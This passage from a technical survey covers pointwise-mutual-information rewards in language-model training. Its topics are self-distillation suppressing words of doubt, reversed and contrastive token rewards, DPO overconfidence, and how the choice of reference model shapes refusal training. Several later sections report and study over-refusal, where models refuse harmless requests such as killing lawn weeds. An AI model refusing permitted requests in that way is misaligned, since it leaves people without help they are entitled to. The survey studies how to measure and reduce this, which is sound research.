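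Current practice uses the correction selectively. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared four ways of scoring options on 15 models. PMI was the best method for all 15 on OpenBookQA, 10 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on CommonsenseQA, and the standard prescribes it for those three tests. For five others, including ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, it prescribes dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. PMI was not the best method for any model on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag.

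The amount of computation also influenced the choice. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, PMI was the best method for 8 of the 15 models, but it requires a second calculation for every option, and dividing by length came within half a point of the best method on average. For yes-or-no questions, Gu and colleagues use plain probability. They acknowledge that PMI could correct a bias towards "yes", but argue that a model should be able to produce such common words without this correction. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to the same three tests.

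Stronger models rarely need PMI scoring because they can read a list of options labelled A to D and answer with a letter, which removes the differences in wording between the answers being scored. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with PMI. The weakest eight models scored close to chance with letters, so Gu and colleagues run both versions and report the better one. PMI scoring is therefore mainly useful for small models and for large ones early in training.

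### What a visible solution does to doubt

Calibration also covers the confidence a model expresses in words. Models trained to reason often write "Wait" or "Maybe". Self-distillation rewards each token by its conditional PMI with privileged context, such as a worked solution, and can train models to stop writing these expressions of doubt.

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing "Wait" at some point, and the scoring copy, which can see the solution, has a 0.1% chance. The reward for "Wait" is log(0.001/0.10), or −4.6. Like "I don't know", "Wait" scores low because a writer who has the solution seldom needs it. The reward discourages "Wait" even at points where stopping would have exposed a mistake.

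In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's writing changes when it can see a solution. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts. They counted how often ten words of doubt appeared in its responses: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

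| What the model could see | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and a response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Problem and full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses account for part of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8. Per 1,000 tokens, the number of such words fell from 14.0 to 4.7, a factor of three instead of 21.

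Without a solution in view, words of doubt make up about one token in 72, so they aren't rare. "Wait" gets its low score from a small numerator and a fairly large denominator, whereas rare-event bias comes from a small denominator. The low score is therefore a related defect of PMI rewards, not an example of rare-event bias. In both cases, PMI measures how closely an output is associated with something, which may have little to do with the output's value.

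### Does removing doubt make reasoning worse?

Kim and colleagues next trained the same model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 correct responses written without it. Accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems was:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
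| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Correct examples thus made the model much worse. But the two sets of examples differed in length as well as in how much doubt they expressed. Those written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the others, so the model may also have learned to skip steps it needed.

To isolate the effect of doubt, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, but gave the ten words a negative training signal everywhere, even in correct responses. The responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as in self-distillation, though by less. This is better evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the damage. It doesn't fully separate the effect of suppressing doubt from that of disrupting the model's word choice in general, because "check" and "actually"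 have other uses, and penalising ten neutral words of similar frequency might also reduce accuracy.

In self-distillation, the model learns from scores that a copy of itself gives its responses, instead of imitating finished ones. With the full solution as context, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while ordinary reinforcement learning brought small gains on both. Updating the scoring copy along with the model worsened the results, because a more confident model makes a more confident scoring copy, which then discourages doubt further.

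The strongest reply is that shorter, more confident reasoning works better in some subjects. Kim and colleagues cite results by Jonas Hübotter and others, whose version of self-distillation outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter responses and fewer expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues think the results differ from theirs because the tasks were less varied. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim and colleagues trained on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on different ones.

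They tested this by varying the number of training problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, self-distillation fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar test problems, it made the model worse at every training set size, especially the smallest. Expressing doubt seems to help with new types of problem but be unnecessary for familiar ones. This fits the chemistry results, although the experiment varied the number of mathematics problems, not the subject.

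A model can benefit from doubting its work even when most of its doubts are unfounded. In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off failed solutions partway through and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in a correct answer. Without the inserted sentence, some attempts also recovered, but almost none did when the cut came late. Yet when four reasoning models questioned their own work without having found an explicit error, the work was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average. Such doubts can still be useful because a false alarm uses some extra tokens, while a missed error can lead to a wrong answer.

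Self-distillation doesn't always shorten reasoning. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models that can answer with or without an explicit reasoning phase. When both copies used that phase, responses grew by 17.9% and average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%. When only the scoring copy skipped it, responses shrank by 26.0% and accuracy fell to 36.6%. Some of the loss of expressed doubt in other experiments may therefore come from a difference in style between the copies. However, training responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so training acted only on the opening of a long solution.

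### Reversing the reward

One response to a reward that penalises useful words is to reverse its sign. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that token rewards on competition problems strongly penalised "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". Some log-ratios reached −20, meaning that the solution made the token almost 500 million times less likely. Tokens that follow naturally once the answer is known, such as "Given" and "Assign", earned large positive rewards.

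Their method adds a reversed token reward to the usual reward for correct final answers. If u is the log-ratio, the reversed reward before weighting is

−½ [log(1 + e^u) − log 2]

| Log-ratio u (the usual reward) | Reversed reward |
|---|---|
| −20 | 0.35 |
| −4.6 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −2.16 |

The bonus for a token such as "Wait" can't exceed ½ log 2, or 0.35, so a log-ratio of −20 has hardly more influence than one of −4.6. Positive PMI also limits the effect of negative scores, but with a hard cutoff at zero. The penalty for tokens that the solution makes more likely has no limit.

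A second safeguard turns off the extra reward when the scoring copy becomes too certain, as measured by entropy. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Most other tokens then have probabilities so close to zero that numerical limits determine the log-ratio, which is a form of the tail error. The method records the median entropy during the first five training steps, turns the reward off if entropy falls below 93% of that median, and turns it back on when entropy recovers.

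Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained five models on mathematics and tested them on four sets of competition problems and one of university science problems. The average accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 30.6 | 57.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 47.6 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 62.8 |
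| Olmo3-7B, instruction-tuned | 40.4 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, reasoning version | 62.0 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.5 | 34.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 |

Each trained model's result comes from the checkpoint with the highest average score on these same tests, which inflates the scores of all the methods somewhat. But the methods rank in the same order for all five models, and most of the gaps between self-distillation and the reversed reward are too large for this inflation to explain.

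The results also depended on the safeguards. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reversing the reward without the bound gave 49.5%, less than ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the entropy rule, both Qwen3 models in that test improved quickly and then collapsed around step 90, while an Olmo model finished the run without trouble. When Shen, Cheng and colleagues removed the comparison with the solution and based the token reward on the model's own probabilities alone, all three models collapsed within about 70 steps. That reward reinforced whatever the model already tended to write, so the gain seems to depend on the information in the solution.

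High PMI with the solution can be a sign of useful content. Suppose the correct answer is 42, and seeing the solution raises the probability of "42" from 0.3 to 0.9. The reversed reward for writing it is −0.35, so only the separate reward for correct final answers teaches the model to write "42". Reversal seems to work because it encourages the model to keep searching. It treats useful content and empty confidence alike.

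### Separating style from content

A more selective approach compares a correct solution with a wrong one. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) divided tokens into style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and content tokens, such as numbers and mathematical symbols. When the scoring copy saw a correct solution, the average size of the log-ratio was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for content tokens. The two copies' predictions thus differed more per token on style than on content, which is why they call the problem style drift.

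Their method, also called RLCSD, gives the scoring copy a correct solution and then several wrong ones, in an otherwise identical prompt that presents each as correct. The new score is

log π(token | correct solution) − log [average of π(token | wrong solution)]

The probability without any solution cancels out. In the invented example, suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.10 without a solution, 0.001 with the correct one and 0.0012 with a wrong one. Its score changes from −4.6 to −0.18, because both solutions lower its probability by about the same factor. If a wrong solution lowers the probability of "42" to 0.05, the score for "42" rises from 1.10 to 2.89.

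The method uses this score only to strengthen or weaken the training signal from the final answer, never to reverse it. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a correct solution alone instead of the comparison lowered average accuracy from 78.4% to 74.8% in mathematics and from 68.2% to 61.5% on logic puzzles. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.4 points in mathematics and 5.1 points on logic puzzles with this model, and by 0.5 and 3.3 points with the eight-billion-parameter one.

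A comparison of this kind can also fail badly. In August 2026, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues reported tests at Salesforce with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI (*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*). They scored each token by comparing its probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a plausible but wrong one. On AIME 2025 problems, a correct response had a higher average score than an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Five ways of adding the score to reinforcement learning gave accuracies of 24.2% to 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on final answers alone.

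The wording of the explanations may account for the difference from RLCSD. Nguyen and colleagues had another model write the explanations and told it to hide some numbers in the helpful one but state them in the wrong one. The score could therefore depend on an explanation's form as well as its correctness. Pan and colleagues kept the form of the prompt the same and used complete solutions on both sides of the comparison.

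In a separate analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found that the most uncertain tenth of token positions carried 57% to 71% of the total token signal, measured by absolute size, compared with 10% if the signal were spread evenly. This concentration isn't necessarily harmful, since an uncertain position may be where a solution succeeds or fails. But if the score doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, it adds the most noise where the model is easiest to push in a wrong direction.

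The same check gave a very different result in biology, where the scoring copy saw only the correct answer. A correct response outscored an incorrect one 81% to 92% of the time, and self-distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 31.5% to 58.3% without a reasoning phase and from 26.3% to 54.3% with one. Two subjects and two different models are too few to establish a rule, but checking whether correct responses outscore incorrect ones takes little compute compared with a failed training run.

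### Confidence after preference training

Preference training with DPO, which uses the log-ratio as an implicit reward, can harm calibration even when it fits its data perfectly. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers. It gives its favourite a probability of 70%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. People who know the truth compare the two answers each time, and therefore prefer the favourite in 70% of cases. DPO fits these preferences by making the log-ratios of the two answers differ by

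log(0.7/0.3) / β = 0.85/β

With β = 1, the odds on the favourite rise from 2.33 to 5.44, a probability of 84.5%. With β = 0.1, the probability becomes 99.99%. In both cases the favourite is still right only 70% of the time. DPO has learned the preferences correctly, but it adds them to a reference model that already reflects the same evidence, so it counts that evidence again. A small β magnifies the effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues more generally that DPO fits the probability of a preference rather than the probability of an output, which pushes the model towards overconfidence in preferred responses.

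Reward extrapolation can also make a student overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a calibrated teacher gives one of them a probability of 70% while the reference model gives it 50%. A student trained with λ = 1 also gives that answer 70%, but the probability rises to 74% at λ = 1.25, 84% at λ = 2 and 97% at λ = 4. Accuracy tests that count only the most probable answer would show no change.

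There are fewer direct measurements of calibration than arguments about it. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compares DPO with a version that gives uncertain preference pairs less weight. The weighted version had a lower expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and a lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidence). When prompts contained irrelevant details, DPO's calibration error rose by 0.02, while the weighted version's stayed within 0.01 of its usual level. But the confidence values came partly from verifiers and a model acting as a judge, so the results don't directly show how well the trained model's own token probabilities match its accuracy.

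DPO can also improve calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has a model state its confidence in each factual claim, then builds pairs of responses that make the same claims with different stated confidence. Comparing freely written responses would instead mostly reflect which claims they contain. The preferred response in each pair expresses less confidence in wrong claims and more in right ones. The log-ratio then rewards better-calibrated statements, so its effect on expressed confidence depends heavily on the preferences in the training pairs. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead recalibrates models after preference training has changed their probabilities.

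The evidence on doubt in self-distillation consists of word counts and final-answer accuracy, neither of which measures calibration. If most of the doubts that disappear were unfounded, calibration could even improve while the model gets worse at recovering from mistakes. Testing this would require comparing how often doubted and undoubted answers are right, before and after training.

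## Safe refusals under different reference models

"I can't help with that" is a stock reply like "I don't know", and its log-ratio also depends on the reference. Using a pretrained model as the reference would tend to encourage formulaic refusals, even of harmless requests. Using the model's replies to other prompts instead would favour refusals specific to the request, but could also favour harmful answers.

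### One refusal, two references

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make counterfeit money. With invented probabilities, three possible replies compare as follows:

| Reply | Tuned model | Pretrained model | Tuned model, averaged over other prompts | Log-ratio to pretrained model | Log-ratio to other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9.10 | 3.81 |
| Refusal worded for this request | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ | 4.61 | 11.51 |
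| Harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | −2.30 | 11.51 |

With the pretrained model as the reference, the stock refusal scores highest. If it opens a longer reply, it can account for nearly all of that reply's reward. Suppose the next 60 tokens explain the refusal, and the two models assign them nearly the same probabilities, with an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token. The explanation then adds only 1.2 to the reward, so the opening accounts for 88% of the total, and training on this reward mostly teaches a model to start with a fixed phrase.

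The same stock refusal can also score well on harmless requests. Suppose the tuned model wrongly refuses 5% of the time when someone asks how to kill the weeds in a lawn. The pretrained model gives the stock refusal a probability of 0.0001, so its log-ratio is 6.2. Helpful answers as a group rose from 60% under the pretrained model to 95% under the tuned model, a log-ratio of only 0.46. A student trained with a matching KL penalty would also refuse 5% of the time. But with reward extrapolation, the optimal student would refuse 18% of the time at λ = 1.25 and 94% at λ = 2.

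The comparison with other prompts limits the stock refusal's score to 3.91, because the tuned model gives this reply to 2% of all prompts. A refusal that names the problem with counterfeiting scores much higher, but so does the harmful answer, because PMI measures how closely a reply fits its prompt, not whether the reply is safe. MIPO, which trains on this comparison, multiplies each reply's probability by its ratio when β = 1. Among these three replies, the specific refusal's share would rise from 0.1% to 66%, and the harmful answer's from 0.01% to 6.6%.

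This reward discourages refusals of harmless requests. If the model refuses an ordinary request 0.5% of the time, the stock refusal scores log(0.005/0.02), or −1.39. The weed question is harder because the model refuses it 5% of the time, which is above the 2% average and gives the refusal a score of 0.92. False refusals probably occur mostly on requests like this one, which sound dangerous. But only the ranking of replies to the same prompt matters, and a helpful answer about weeds would score far above 0.92. The reward could therefore reduce false refusals even when the refusal's score is positive.

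Rare-event bias would damage refusals only if refusals are rare under the reference, the ratio favours them for that reason, and models trained on the ratio refuse worse as a result. Researchers have measured how common refusals are in pretrained models and how strongly tuning favours openings that begin a refusal. Nobody has isolated how much of that preference comes from rarity, or tested whether that part makes trained models refuse worse.

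### Pretrained models already refuse

Refusals are much more common in real pretrained models than in the example. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested three pretrained models on 100 harmful requests. On average, the models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B on another set of harmful requests.

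If those averages were the probabilities for a single request, refusals as a group would have a log-ratio of log(0.90/0.48), or 0.63, instead of 9.10. On harmless requests, pretrained and chat models in *Base LLMs refuse too* both refused 3% of the time, which would make the log-ratio zero. An exact phrase can still be rare when refusals in general are common, so whether refusals count as rare depends partly on whether one looks at the phrase or the decision to refuse. The implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording.

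Some of these refusals may come from chatbot text in the pretraining data. Readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that the developers of two of the models had filtered their data for safety or may have added synthetic text. The third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests, though often by claiming not to understand. In a later check, Pythia, an older open model, had a refusal rate of 13%.

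In DPO, the reference model usually refuses even more often, because developers often start from a model that already follows instructions. If the reference refuses a request 75% of the time, refusals as a group can't have a log-ratio above 0.29.

A low reference probability for the refusal can also make DPO less demanding. Liao and colleagues point out that the reference model sets a margin for each preference pair. Suppose that after training, the refusal's log-ratio exceeds the harmful answer's by log 100. If the harmful answer was ten times as likely as the refusal under the reference, the refusal is now only ten times as likely as the harmful answer. If the refusal was already nine times as likely, it is now 900 times as likely. DPO assigns both outcomes the same loss, although the first model still gives the harmful answer in one of every 11 cases where it gives one of these two replies.

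### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took 330 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, and calculated the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained models' predictions at each token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. The tuned models' refusals were also formulaic. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

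Pretrained models can often finish a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained Llama's replies with one of five refusal phrases, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. This supports the idea that a log-ratio would mainly reward the opening of a refusal. But Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful answers, so we can only infer how the reward would be divided within an actual refusal.

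*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that, across three model families, tuning raised the log-odds of a refusing first token over a complying one by an average of 5.0 to 11.6 on harmful requests. This increase equals the refusing opening's log-ratio minus the complying opening's, so the ratio strongly favours refusing openings. But developers tuned the models to refuse such requests, so the gap would be large even if rarity contributed nothing.

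The concentration at the start also appears outside safety. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes a similar decline in disagreement between instruction-tuned and pretrained models as a response goes on. Some of the difference is stylistic. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), the tokens that a pretrained Llama model favoured more than a tuned one did were mostly formatting and punctuation.

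A model's strong preference for one opening may be weak evidence that the opening is good. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one first token when answering mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with any of the other leading candidates barely changed its accuracy. The pretrained version's preference was much weaker but more closely related to accuracy, which fell from 70% for the most probable first token to 55% for the twentieth. Nobody has reported the same test for refusals.

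The concentration of safety training's effect on early tokens is partly a result of the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses, the average suppression of unsafe tokens on the paper's measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

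### How training to refuse can cause compliance

Preference training can make a model refuse less even when every label favours refusal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one but less likely overall, so probability moves to some third response.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the token's raw score. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the text's list towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected token's. Whatever those two tokens' lists have in common cancels, so the scores that rise most belong to tokens whose lists resemble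 the remaining difference.

Suppose one entry measures agreement, with values of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" changes the model's own entry in the direction of −1 − (−2), or +1, which is towards agreement. If each training step adds 1 to that entry and nothing else changes, the probabilities might develop like this:

| | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
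| Before training | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| After one step | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| After two steps | 87% | 13% | 0.2% |

After training, "No" is 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, exactly in line with the training data, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes".

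Researchers also used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled refusals as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

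This is strong evidence that preference training can damage refusals, but it isn't evidence of rare-event bias. Refusals were common under the reference, and probability moved away from them because the paired responses were too similar. The reference adds only a constant to each pair's margin, so it affects the size of the pair's gradient, while the two responses determine the direction.

The proposed remedy is to remove similar pairs before training. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal lists over all positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. The similarity score is

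H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses prevented the drop too, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter therefore discards most of the data, at least when a model generates both responses itself. DPO on responses from a variety of models, labelled by people, needed no filter.

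Later work finds the problem outside DPO too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers can lose probability, or barely gain any, in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) adds that wrong responses do more damage when the model considers them improbable. This harm comes from penalising improbable responses, whereas rare-event bias rewards them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity differently.

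Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. At that objective's optimum, each of those responses has at most 1/e (37%) of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. They replace log z in the loss with (log z)/z, where z is the trained model's probability divided by the reference's. A rejected response that falls to 30% of its reference probability then scores −4.0 instead of −1.2, so a smaller change is enough to separate the pair. The new loss reduced displacement when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and the model performed about as well as with DPO. They didn't test it on refusals.

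### Evidence on over-refusal

Experiments with ordinary supervised training suggest that formulaic refusals cause over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 responses to harmful requests, and varied only the form of those 256 responses. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied on one test of harmless requests that sound harmful and one test of genuinely harmful requests.

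| Form of the training responses | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Even a polite opening with no refusal in it made the model refuse far more harmless requests than reasons alone did. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening teaches the model to react to surface features such as risky words. In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training responses for requests that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless uses of it fell from 88% to 72%. However, removing the fixed opening raised compliance with harmful requests by a few percentage points on this test.

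These forms of response resemble those the two references would encourage. A reward measured against a pretrained model favours the fixed opening, and one measured against other prompts favours naming the request. The first would plausibly increase over-refusal and the second reduce it, but Kim and Kim didn't use a log-ratio, so their results don't test this.

Other explanations of over-refusal don't need a reference model either. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a refusal margin for a harmless prompt x:

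log π(refusal|x) − log π(helpful answer|x)

They show that learning to refuse harmful requests raises this margin if the update for those requests resembles the update for refusing x more than the one for answering it. They found this pattern in a Llama 2 chat model. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) attributes false refusals to the closeness of some harmless prompts' internal representations to those of harmful ones. Safety training during pretraining may have similar effects. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the model SafeLM labeled a Shakespearean style inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

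Results for DPO itself are mixed. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that after supervised training in Hausa, a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper attributes this to DPO widening the gap between refusal and compliance, but that alone wouldn't explain fewer refusals of harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that false refusal rates stayed fairly stable in most models after DPO on safety data. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, whose rate rose above 20% with close to 4,000 training examples.

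Some work varies the comparison without varying the reference model. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compares a model's predictions with and without an instruction that strongly encourages refusal. It uses the difference to identify refusal tokens and reduce over-refusal during generation. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) comes closer to varying the reference model by comparing DPO with SimPO, a similar method that has none. However, it studies refusals to answer questions about images that don't contain enough evidence. SimPO also divides log-probabilities by length and requires a minimum lead for the preferred response, so any difference in refusals could have several causes.

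No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only the reference model and measured over-refusal. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same preference pairs, one with a pretrained reference and the other with an instruction-tuned reference, and count each copy's refusals of harmful and harmless requests.
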